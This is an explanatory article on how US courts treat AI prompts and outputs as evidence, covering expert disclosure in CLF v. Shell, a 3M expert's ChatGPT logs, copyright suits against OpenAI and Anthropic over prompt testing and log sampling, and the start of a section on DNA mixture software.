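The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group based in Boston, sued several Shell companies in July 2021 over a fuel storage terminal on the New Haven waterfront. CLF alleges the companies failed to prepare the terminal for rising seas and stronger storms, so a flood could carry oil and toxic chemicals into nearby neighbourhoods. Shell calls the claims "unfounded" (Clark, 2026, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*).

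CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to explain what Shell knew about these risks and when. She worked from the documents that the defendants had produced in discovery. There were too many to read one by one, so her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to pick out the ones worth reading. According to *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an analysis by the legal research company Minerva26, he reached the models through Microsoft's Azure service, on a server that CLF says it rented for this case alone.

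According to CLF, the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on the documents they exchange. Oreskes then read every document on the lists. In September 2025 she testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" and that the model had generated nothing in her report.

She had also disclosed the use of AI in the report itself, which CLF served in early May 2025. The report identified certain search terms and their frequencies, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). That is far more detail than Charles Ranson could offer in *Weber*, but the defendants also wanted the prompts and the model's answers. The timeline in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) puts the AI review between March and July 2025, so part of it apparently took place after Oreskes finished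 the report. Without dated prompts, the defendants cannot tell which searches shaped the report.

### Search terms and prompts

CLF answered that no prompts existed. It said Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already disclosed. At her deposition, Shell's lawyer had described a prompt as something that makes the AI do the thinking. Oreskes had replied that her team did nothing of the kind and that the AI had sifted documents by keyword.

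GPT-4o has no keyword mode, however. A conventional search program returns every file that contains the exact words "sea level rise", so anyone who runs the same search on the same files gets the same list. A language model treats whatever text it receives as a prompt. As Minerva26 points out, using one as a filter requires putting an instruction around the search term, such as an order to review a document, decide whether it discusses sea-level rise and list its number if it does.

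CLF did not disclose that surrounding instruction, which engineers call a wrapper prompt. It can affect the results as much as the search term. An instruction to list documents that "mention" sea-level rise will probably produce a different list from an instruction to list documents that "show the company knew about" it, even with the same search term.

Kaurov's own declaration undercut the idea of a simple keyword search. In it, he said he had used "prompts" and outputs "interactively" to find potentially relevant documents. Someone who works that way looks at what comes back, adjusts the request and tries again. A final list of terms leaves out the earlier attempts and the reasons for abandoning them.

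### The order of 18 May 2026

The Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co* records that in December 2025 the defendants asked the court to make CLF produce the materials or, failing that, to impose sanctions for evidence CLF had not preserved. They also complained that uploading confidential documents to an outside AI service had breached a court order. The parties settled that point in April 2026 during a four-hour court-ordered meeting, leaving only the prompts and outputs in dispute.

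Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish heard argument on 14 May and ruled four days later in a short docket entry. Mayer Brown and Dechert both describe the ruling as apparently the first federal decision to require an expert to disclose AI prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026) reproduces most of the entry. Farrish rejected three arguments from CLF.

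CLF first argued that an expert's prompts fall outside the scope of discovery. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery". Here, Oreskes's methodology included how her team narrowed down the defendants' documents. The idea is older than language models. Minerva26 notes that since a 2012 case, *Da Silva Moore*, courts have let parties discover how an opponent's software selected documents for review, including search terms and sampling rules. Farrish applied the same approach to a witness who would testify.

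CLF then relied on an agreement the two sides had made by email in August 2024 to keep experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" out of discovery. At the hearing, it argued that a prompt was a kind of note. Farrish held that such an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block relevant discovery, and this one did not mention AI.

Finally, CLF said that it had nothing left to produce. A court normally accepts such a statement because it cannot order a party to hand over what does not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* explains that to challenge it, the other side needs evidence, not just suspicion, that the production is incomplete. Kaurov's use of the word "prompts" supplied that evidence.

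Farrish ordered CLF to revise its answers to any written questions or document requests that called for AI "prompts and/or queries" used by Oreskes or her team, though he did not find that CLF was hiding anything. If a diligent search turned up nothing more, CLF had to say so in a signed response, and it could face sanctions if that later proved untrue. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that he did not impose sanctions, rule on prompts written by lawyers or decide whether Oreskes could testify.

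### The stay and Judge Oliver's ruling

CLF objected on 1 June, the day it was due to comply, and asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to suspend the order. He did so two days later. A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so CLF needed to show a definite error. Among its grounds were the following:

- Farrish had applied the general rule on relevance, when a narrower clause of Rule 26 covers the "facts or data considered" by an expert. Oreskes had considered documents, not prompts.
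- The defendants had asked for the prompts only by email and letter, and a court cannot enforce an informal request.
- The precedent that Farrish cited on methodology, *Macchia v. ADP*, had nothing to do with experts.
- The agreement of August 2024 did protect this kind of preliminary research.
- The defendants had asked too late, and their request overlapped with a separate motion to exclude Oreskes's testimony.

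In June, Minerva26 thought the second argument was the most likely to succeed because it would have let Oliver cancel the order without deciding anything about AI. The defendants replied in a brief that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts, Shell Contends*.

On 20 November 2026, Oliver overruled every objection, lifted the stay and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. CLF may have weakened its argument about informal requests in September 2025, when it served signed responses that objected to the requests on other grounds but never mentioned that they had arrived by email.

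Oliver gave a second reason for the order, which may matter more than the first. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to state every opinion along with "the basis and reasons" for it. He held that when an expert's team uses prompts to decide which documents she reviews, those prompts are part of the basis. This reasoning applies even if, as CLF argued, Oreskes never considered the prompts. She may never have read one, but they help explain why she relied on these documents and not others.

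The two reasons have different consequences for an opponent. If prompts are merely discoverable, the opponent has to know that an expert used AI and ask for them. If they are part of the basis for an opinion, the expert has to include them in the report even if no one asks. An opponent could then argue that a report without them is incomplete when it arrives.

The ruling does not bind other federal judges. Because it concerned prompts used to select evidence, it is less useful to a party that wants to know whether an expert used ChatGPT to correct grammar.

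### What CLF can still produce

CLF has described its records in increasingly definite terms. In August 2025, it told the defendants that no "experimental prompts" had been stored. In December, Kaurov declared that he had not kept "a complete native prompt/output log", which does not rule out an incomplete one. By June 2026, CLF maintained that no log existed in any form. These statements could all be true, but the defendants had some reason to ask for a signed answer.

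Several other sources might fill part of the gap. Kaurov used a programming interface, so software must have sent his requests to the model. If he still has a script, it may contain the wrapper prompt, even though nobody saved the exchanges. He can also testify about what he remembers. According to Minerva26, Microsoft may keep prompts and outputs temporarily to watch for abuse of its service, and CLF probably has to ask for them, because Kaurov was Microsoft's customer. But the review ended in mid-2025, so Microsoft has most likely deleted any temporary copy.

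CLF may therefore comply with the order by signing a statement that nothing exists. The dispute would then move from disclosure to preservation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order a remedy if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have kept for the lawsuit and the loss harmed the other side. The most severe remedies, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the material. Nobody has shown such intent here. Minerva26 asks whether CLF's lawyers took part in the decision not to save a log or left it to a research assistant, but the briefs don't contain an answer.

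If the defendants receive the prompts on 18 December, they will have 27 days to test them on a dated version of GPT-4o before OpenAI shuts down the last of those versions.

The November ruling did not decide the separate motion to exclude Oreskes under *Daubert*, which was still pending in June 2026. Missing prompts could strengthen such a motion, since CLF has to satisfy Rule 702. CLF can answer that the method was a historian reading documents, and that anyone can read those documents.

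### Documents that the expert never saw

This answer covers only the documents that the model selected. Oreskes reads those, so she will notice any irrelevant ones, such as a canteen menu, and put them aside. But if the model misses an engineer's memo about raising a flood wall, she will not know that the memo exists, however carefully she reads the others.

According to Clark, the defendants also feared that the AI might have hallucinated. That seems a smaller risk in this set-up, because an invented Bates number would lead to no document or to an irrelevant one. In their June brief, the defendants raised the more serious question of whether "relevant information was excluded from consideration".

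Because the documents are their own, the defendants can find the flood-wall memo and show it to Oreskes in front of the jury, an advantage many opponents would lack. But they cannot tell whether she read it and thought it unimportant or never saw it, and after more than a year she may not be able to tell either. She can defend her judgement if she read the memo, but her research was incomplete if she never saw it.

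Lawyers who use software to sort documents have a standard way to look for such holes, which is to sample the rejects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model chooses 3,000 documents out of 100,000 and the expert finds 1,500 of those relevant. The opponent takes 1,000 documents at random from the 97,000 that the model rejected and finds ten relevant ones. The estimated number of relevant documents that the model missed is

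97,000 × 10 / 1,000 = 970

and the share of all relevant documents that reached the expert, known as recall, is

1,500 / (1,500 + 970) ≈ 61%

With only ten finds in the sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 76%. The ten documents may be more informative than the percentage. If they resemble the ones the expert read, the omission probably makes little difference. But if eight of them describe flood precautions in engineers' language, without the word "climate", the filter has systematically removed evidence that favours the defendants.

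This test requires only the list of documents that reached the expert, not the prompts or the model, so it would work even after GPT-4o is no longer available. If the lists of Bates numbers survive, they could be more useful to the defendants than the prompts. The parties' dispute covered outputs as well as prompts, but Farrish mentioned only prompts and queries in the sentence setting out what CLF had to do.

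The prompts would help to explain a gap once the opponent had found it. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) says that prompts can reveal "the assumptions underlying the analysis". They can also reveal any mismatch between what the expert asked the model to find and what the expert says the documents show. If the expert told the model to find evidence that Shell knew about flooding, but not evidence of what Shell did in response, that omission would be a good subject for cross-examination.

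### The 3M expert's ChatGPT logs

On 24 January 2020, leaking gas exploded at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a factory in northwest Houston. The explosion killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes, according to *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026). Federal investigators traced the leak to a degraded and badly crimped hose. The gas ignited when an employee turned on the lights.

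Residents sued Watson Grinding and 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the factory's gas detection system. They alleged that 3M had not serviced it properly. 3M blamed Watson Grinding and hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering to write an independent report. He charged $475 an hour, about $90,000 in total, for the 30-page report.

One of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-written. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, and he returned with 350 pages of them, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*.

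In one prompt, Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M". The report was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the explosion. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

The request for a 0% finding undermines his independence because it set the conclusion before the report was written. The question about the pictures undermines his claim to expertise, though less conclusively. An engineer might ask that question to test whether ChatGPT could recognise the equipment, so a lawyer would check the surrounding pages of the log to see whether he already knew what it was.

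### The trial and the verdict

3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then took the unusual step of calling him to the stand themselves and questioned him about his use of AI. They claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. That figure depends on what counts as ChatGPT's work when a person edits the text afterwards.

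In August 2026, the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

The logs may have damaged 3M's case, but the verdict does not prove that they did. The jurors also had to decide whether 3M had maintained the gas detectors properly, a question unrelated to ChatGPT. 3M also plans to appeal two similar decisions that found it partly responsible for the same explosion. If the jury had simply been punishing 3M for its expert, it might have assigned the company more than 30% of the blame.

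An expert witness writing in Plagiarism Today thinks 3M probably did not know how heavily Autenrieth had relied on ChatGPT, because the company tried to disqualify him once his reliance on it came out. The writer also asks whether 3M's contract with Autenrieth mentioned AI. A party that hires an expert has as much reason as its opponent to want the expert's AI logs, and it can ask for them before the report goes out.

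### Cross-examination without a rerun

Lawyers could question Autenrieth without running ChatGPT again. A lawyer can ask a witness why he told the model what to conclude, and the answer does not depend on whether the model would write the same report twice, even though ChatGPT chose its tokens at random and OpenAI may have changed the model since. For this purpose, it was enough that the work was auditable in the sense used earlier.

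The log would be less useful for deciding whether the report was right, because ChatGPT could have produced a sound account of the gas detectors in response to a slanted request. To check the report's accuracy, the plaintiffs would need another engineer to inspect the evidence. A rerun with a neutral prompt might show how much the slant had changed the text, but the engineer's assessment would matter more.

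An equally full log would probably have been less useful to Shell's lawyers. Most prompts for finding documents sound harmless when a lawyer reads them aloud, because any damage is in the documents the model did not list. The lawyers would need a log that included the model's answers, and they would still have to examine the rejected documents themselves.

| What the opponent wants to know | Shell case | 3M case |
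|---|---|---|
| Did the expert use AI? | Yes, her report disclosed it | Yes, but the plaintiffs had to find out |
| What did the team ask the model? | Only some search terms are known | The logs contain the prompts |
| Did the prompts favour one side? | Unknown | Yes, at least one asked for a 0% finding |
| What did the model leave out? | Unknown without the lists it returned | The logs alone cannot answer this |
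| Are the expert's conclusions right? | Check them against the documents | Check them against the physical evidence |

In the table, Oreskes looks worse on records than Autenrieth, although she was more open about using AI and relied on it for less. Part of the reason is technical. ChatGPT normally saves a user's conversations in the account, so Autenrieth had a record without having planned one. Kaurov's arrangement was better suited to confidential documents but left a poorer record, because a programming interface like Azure's generally gives the customer no such history. The customer's own software has to save each exchange.

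Keeping both would have been easy. A program that sends a document to a model can write the prompt, the model's name, the date and the answer to a file at the same time. For a list of Bates numbers, the file would be small.

An expert who exports a log can also delete a conversation before handing over the rest, and the remaining pages will not show that anything is missing. The plaintiffs in the 3M case had less reason to worry about this because of what Autenrieth had left in the log.

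### Burden and protected drafts

Lawyers have raised serious objections to making experts disclose their prompts. Mayer Brown warns that parties may now demand every prompt, refinement, system instruction and chat log, even when nobody would ordinarily have kept them. An expert may try dozens of questions and discard most of them. The firm thinks courts will have to separate the exchanges that shape an expert's method from discarded preliminary research, and it finds little existing law on where to draw the line. Melissa Weberman, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told Clark that some people use AI almost like Google, and "we have never thought that Google entries would be discoverable".

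Requiring experts to disclose their exchanges with a model also conflicts with a protection they already have. Since 2010, Rule 26 has shielded drafts of an expert's report and most communications between the expert and the lawyers who hired them. The protection was added because, without it, lawyers had been hiring one expert to consult and another to testify, and experts had become wary of writing anything down. If every exchange with a model is open to the other side, lawyers and experts may return to those habits, and some experts will choose tools that keep no history.

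One reader of eDiscovery Today objected on similar grounds to how Farrish interpreted the agreement between CLF and the defendants. The reader thought the two sides had plainly meant to exchange final reports without examining how they were written, whatever sources the expert had consulted, including an AI.

The objection about burden is weaker for future cases than it was for CLF. Searching for prompts a year later takes a lot of work and may turn up nothing, but saving them at the time is easy. The objection about drafts is harder to dismiss, because an exchange with a chatbot often mixes research with writing. An expert may ask a model to analyse a set of maintenance records and then, in the same chat, to shorten the paragraph that describes them.

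A court could require experts to disclose prompts that select or analyse evidence and let them keep private those that only help with writing, but this rule might protect some revealing exchanges. Oreskes's prompts would be disclosed. Autenrieth's request for a report showing that 3M was "0% at fault" was, on its face, a request for help with writing, yet it was one of the most revealing things in the logs. His case was in a Texas court, where the federal rule on drafts did not apply. In a federal court, his client could at least have argued for keeping that exchange private.

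A better division might be between the expert's instructions and the model's output. The expert would disclose every prompt that asked for or suggested a conclusion, but could black out the model's draft paragraphs. The other side would learn what the expert had told the model to do without seeing the unfinished report. Some prompts contain a pasted draft, and a judge might have to review those in private.

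Disclosure can also help the expert. An expert who asked a model for the strongest case in 3M's favour, and immediately afterwards for the strongest case against it, would want the jury to see both prompts. Arnold & Porter says more generally that prompts showing a disciplined approach may add to an expert's credibility.

So far, the protection for a prompt has depended largely on who wrote it. In *United States v. Heppner*, the court denied protection to a criminal defendant who had used a public AI service without direction from his lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, the courts protected people representing themselves because they were doing the work of a lawyer. Prompts that lawyers write are usually better protected than either. This gives parties a reason to have a lawyer run the search and pass the results to the expert, who would then have no prompts to disclose.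 Oliver's reasoning may not apply to that arrangement, since it concerned prompts used by the expert's own team, but the opponent would have just as much need to know how the documents were chosen.

Parties can also agree in advance whether prompts are discoverable. Minerva26 advises them to name AI prompts, queries and outputs in any agreement about expert discovery, because Farrish would not read "notes" to include them. Such an agreement can either require disclosure of prompts or exclude them, and a party that agrees to exclude them before it knows how the other side's expert will use AI may give up the only means of checking the expert's work.

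## Copyright suits in which the model itself is tested

In the Shell and 3M cases, the experts used a model to help form or write up an opinion about something other than the model. When authors or newspapers sue an AI company for copying their work, the output is evidence about the model itself, which the defendant controls. The company can retrain it, block the prompts that produced a damaging answer and delete other users' conversations. The plaintiffs also have an advantage, because they choose which outputs to put in the complaint.

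### The book summaries in Tremblay v. OpenAI

The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on their books without permission. Their side asked ChatGPT to "summarize in detail" the first part of Tremblay's horror novel *The Cabin at the End of the World*, then asked twice for the next part, and then for the ending. *Complaint* (Tremblay and Awad, 2023) includes these prompts and answers as evidence, along with others about Awad's work. The plaintiffs called the summaries "very accurate" and argued that ChatGPT could have written them only if OpenAI had trained it on the books. They conceded that some details were wrong. ChatGPT's account of Awad's story collection, for instance, places three stories in two different parts of the book.

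eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) reports that OpenAI asked for the account details of everyone who had used ChatGPT to investigate the claims, every prompt and output from their testing before the lawsuit, including the unsuccessful ones, and any notes on their testing methods. The authors suing OpenAI offered only the full conversations behind the examples in the complaint, which OpenAI called "cherry-picked results".

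Failed attempts to get accurate summaries from ChatGPT could help OpenAI's defence. If ChatGPT summarised the scenes that reviewers describe and invented the others, it might have learned about the novel from reviews. The account details could also help, because the complaint leaves open whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the summaries, and an account name might have let OpenAI find the conversations on its own servers.

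### Two rulings on work product

The authors replied that the unsuccessful tests were work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. American courts let an opponent with a strong enough need obtain fact work product, such as a record of measurements, but almost always protect opinion work product, which reveals what a lawyer thinks about the case.

In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand over everything. He thought that settings and unsuccessful results were "more in the nature of bare facts", and that the authors had given up the protection anyway by putting a selection of their results in the complaint. He also rejected their suggestion that OpenAI could prompt ChatGPT itself, writing that OpenAI could not replicate the results without the exact prompts and settings.

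District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed him in August. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). The law firm Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes the protection as covering the results that did not support the authors' claims.

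She had good reason to protect the wording of the prompts, because a series of abandoned prompts shows what the lawyers suspected and where they feared the case was weak. But the number of attempts reveals far less about their thinking, and OpenAI needed to know at least how many there were to judge what the successful results meant.

Tremblay has since joined other authors in a merged class action against OpenAI in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). When OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss a claim, he considered outputs that the plaintiffs had selected, even though they had not attached them to the complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to decide part of the case without a trial (Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum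 of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026).

### One success in a thousand tries

Suppose a model repeats a paragraph of a newspaper article in a fraction p of attempts. As with repeated runs of a legal question, the chance that n tries all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, a single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 tries and 95% in 3,000. Anyone who succeeded would print the same exhibit, a single page with the copied paragraph, which would not show how many tries were made.

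The table shows what that page says about p, depending on how many tries it took to get one success.

| Tries | Best estimate of p | Range consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |

One success in 1,000 tries is strong evidence that the model can repeat the paragraph, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word by chance. It is weak evidence that users typically receive such passages. One example may be enough for a plaintiff who claims that the model has memorised an article, but a plaintiff who claims that readers use ChatGPT in place of the newspaper needs to know how often it produces such passages.

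The settings matter as much as the number of tries. Suppose a model has nearly memorised a 40-token passage, so that at temperature 1 it gives each successive token a probability of 90%. The whole passage appears in 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, of runs. At temperature zero it appears in every run, rounding errors aside. Developers can set the temperature on many models through a programming interface, but people using ordinary ChatGPT cannot.

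### Numerators and denominators in Concord v. Anthropic

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In May 2025, Susan van Keulen, a magistrate judge in California, relied on *Tremblay* to deny Anthropic access to the publishers' undisclosed prompts, but she left it free to ask again.

By October, Magistrate Judge van Keulen had settled on a narrower approach. Because the publishers planned to present evidence that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics had failed, she held that Anthropic must "in fairness" be allowed to show how often they had worked, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She then ordered the publishers to report how many of their prompts appeared in a set of 15,000 exchanges, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had met a guardrail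 or otherwise failed to produce them, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports.

Her December ruling went further. If the publishers were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) lists the counts she required, which included disputed results, such as lyrics Claude had allegedly made up. The publishers also had to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, from tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the suit began. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) explains that this included prompts lawyers had drafted for the investigators.

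Disclosing only the counts of prompts and successes protects the lawyers' strategy better than handing over the prompts, and still lets the other side calculate a success rate. But the significance of a 1% rate depends on whether the tester asked for the lyrics plainly or disguised the request, so full disclosure of the witnesses' prompts is the better test. A lawyer could also get around the order by trying hundreds of prompts alone and giving the investigator only the one that works. The investigator could then truthfully report one success in one try.

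### The New York Times's examples

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and attached, as Exhibit J, examples of output that repeated its articles. In a motion to dismiss two months later, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results. It also said the prompts were deceptive and included parts of the articles the newspaper wanted the model to reproduce. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024) sided with OpenAI. The newspaper denied hacking and said it had simply given the model the first few words or sentences of its articles to see whether it would continue them.

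Both descriptions could be accurate. Prompting a model with an article's own words makes it much more likely to continue with memorised text, so this is a sensible way to find out what the model has memorised. But few readers would use ChatGPT that way to get the news, so the method cannot show how often people receive copied articles.

OpenAI had its own records to search, an advantage that most opponents lack. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the joint name of The Times and the other news publishers suing OpenAI, the company searched them for the Exhibit J examples soon after the complaint. That may be how it arrived at its figure for the number of attempts. The publishers also allege that OpenAI later destroyed nearly all its records of requests made through the programming interface. If so, it may no longer be possible to check the figure against them.

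### Why the publishers wanted users' conversations

Neither side can settle the question by running the prompts again. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4 versions of 2023. It trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of articles, and the publishers say it also built a filter that could block them. A refusal in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what the same prompt would have produced in 2023. Even with the original model, a tester would have to guess what millions of people had asked it.

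Each output in a saved conversation has to be kept with its prompt. If a user pasted an article into the chat and asked for it back with the spelling corrected, the output alone would look as if the model had copied the article from memory. In *Concord*, the *Discovery order* (Van Keulen, 2025) barred Anthropic from separating outputs from their prompts.

In January 2025, the publishers told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that OpenAI was deleting output logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set some logs apart (Wang 2025, *Order*). On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI objected that users own their conversations and that the publishers were asking it to override users' decisions to delete them.

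District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats in June. He said it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If he is right, the surviving chats understate how often copying occurs. But many people delete chats about their health, marriage or job, and the order covered those too. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025.

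### How many conversations are enough?

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They later asked for 120 million dating from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

The *Concord* court had already dealt with the same question, using a standard formula named after the statistician William Cochran. If p is the share of conversations that contain the thing being counted, and ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, the sample needed for 95% confidence is

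n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (ε² × p)

For rare events, precision depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits, n × p. With p at 0.006%, a figure that appears in the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the formula gives:

| Sample of Claude conversations | Who wanted it | Expected hits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Anthropic | 60 | about 25% |
| 5 million | The court | 300 | about 11% |
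| 24.4 million | The publishers | about 1,460 | about 5% |

In the New York case, the publishers' expert expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to be relevant. A sample of 20 million would contain 200 to 1,200 of them, with a margin of error of 14% at the low end and 6% at the high end. That is enough to estimate an overall rate, but it leaves few conversations in each group if the publishers want to compare models, months or newspapers.

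### Handing over the other 99.99%

OpenAI then declined to produce the whole sample and offered to search it on the publishers' behalf. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the publishers' own estimate implied that almost all the conversations were irrelevant, so producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy.

In November 2025, Wang, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ordered OpenAI to produce the user conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and limiting access to the data would fail to protect users. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. He noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

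A party can calculate a rate of copying across 20 million conversations without reading them, but it needs access to them to check that the search missed nothing. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that whoever runs the search decides what counts as a match. The longest word-for-word matches either side has since reported were 29 and 43 words long, so a search for runs of 50 words would have found no copying.

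Privacy protection can also make the data useless. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, almost a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery. The News Plaintiffs say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed as search terms. Masking personal names poses a similar problem because it can hide reporters' bylines.

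### The dispute over the sample

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs contained substantial copying. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These replacements make up roughly 9% of the sample, though the publishers put the figure at 10% in their motion.

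The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding what it could search. In May 2025, OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco declared that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for specific content. According to the publishers, he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI could search such logs and had collected 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, by June 2023. OpenAI said in May 2026 that this collection had been available for inspection for over a year. In August, it told the court that the publishers' sanctions motion attacked routine discovery practices and mischaracterised events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

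A rough calculation shows how much the replacements could matter. OpenAI's expert found 24 conversations in the sample that repeated the publishers' works word for word. At that rate, the missing 9% would contain about two more. If copying was ten times as common in the missing conversations, they would contain about 22. That would nearly double the total, but the rate would still be only around two in a million. The exclusions may matter more. The sample leaves out temporary chats, chats that users had deleted and chats from business customers, so it cannot show how common copying was in those chats.

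### What each test measured

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, reports the 24 matches and the results of three other kinds of test. All the figures are as OpenAI presents them.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of users' conversations by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 word-for-word matches |
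| His prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | Over 68,000 outputs | No matches |
| His "adversarial" prompts, designed to force copying from 19 works | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| The publishers' own attempts to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each |

OpenAI's 24 matches are 0.00012% of the sample. OpenAI reports that The Times and the Daily News group of papers found almost the same rate, 0.00011%. With so few matches, the margin of error is wide, from about 15 to 36 matches. The rate for another publisher, The Intercept, was 0.000002%. That would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so this rate must have a different denominator.

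MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged keeping "tens of billions" of ChatGPT conversations. A rate of 24 word-for-word matches per 20 million conversations is tiny, but it would still produce about 12,000 matches in every ten billion.

The absence of matches in 68,000 outputs is weak evidence that the model never reproduces the publishers' works. If the rate was the same as in users' conversations, a test of that size would find 0.08 matches on average, so it would very likely find none. The result is somewhat stronger evidence than this calculation suggests, because the prompts concerned the publishers' works, while most users ask about other things.

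For the publishers' 250 million prompts, their experts used models that were not public and settings available only through the programming interface. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary users would get, but better evidence of what the models had memorised. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and 2.6% of that number would be about 280,000.

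Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that both sides have asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November 2026. Even if he bars OpenAI from using the sample, the publishers want to use it to show how ChatGPT handles their articles, but not how often it copies them. A jury would then lack the best available evidence of what ordinary users received, and would have to estimate how often ChatGPT copies the articles from prompts that each side had designed.

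## DNA mixture software: random algorithms that courts have accepted

Since before chatbot output reached court, prosecutors have relied on software that uses random draws to work out whose DNA is in a sample. They have done so for more than ten years. The best-known programs are STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Two runs on the same data normally give different answers, and the differences are far larger than the 0.3% that troubled the judge in *Weber*. Most American courts that have considered the programs have still admitted their results.

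### Mixed DNA and the likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about two dozen fixed places, called loci, where its length varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent, and the pair is the person's genotype at that locus. A machine plots the alleles in a sample as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele the sample contains.

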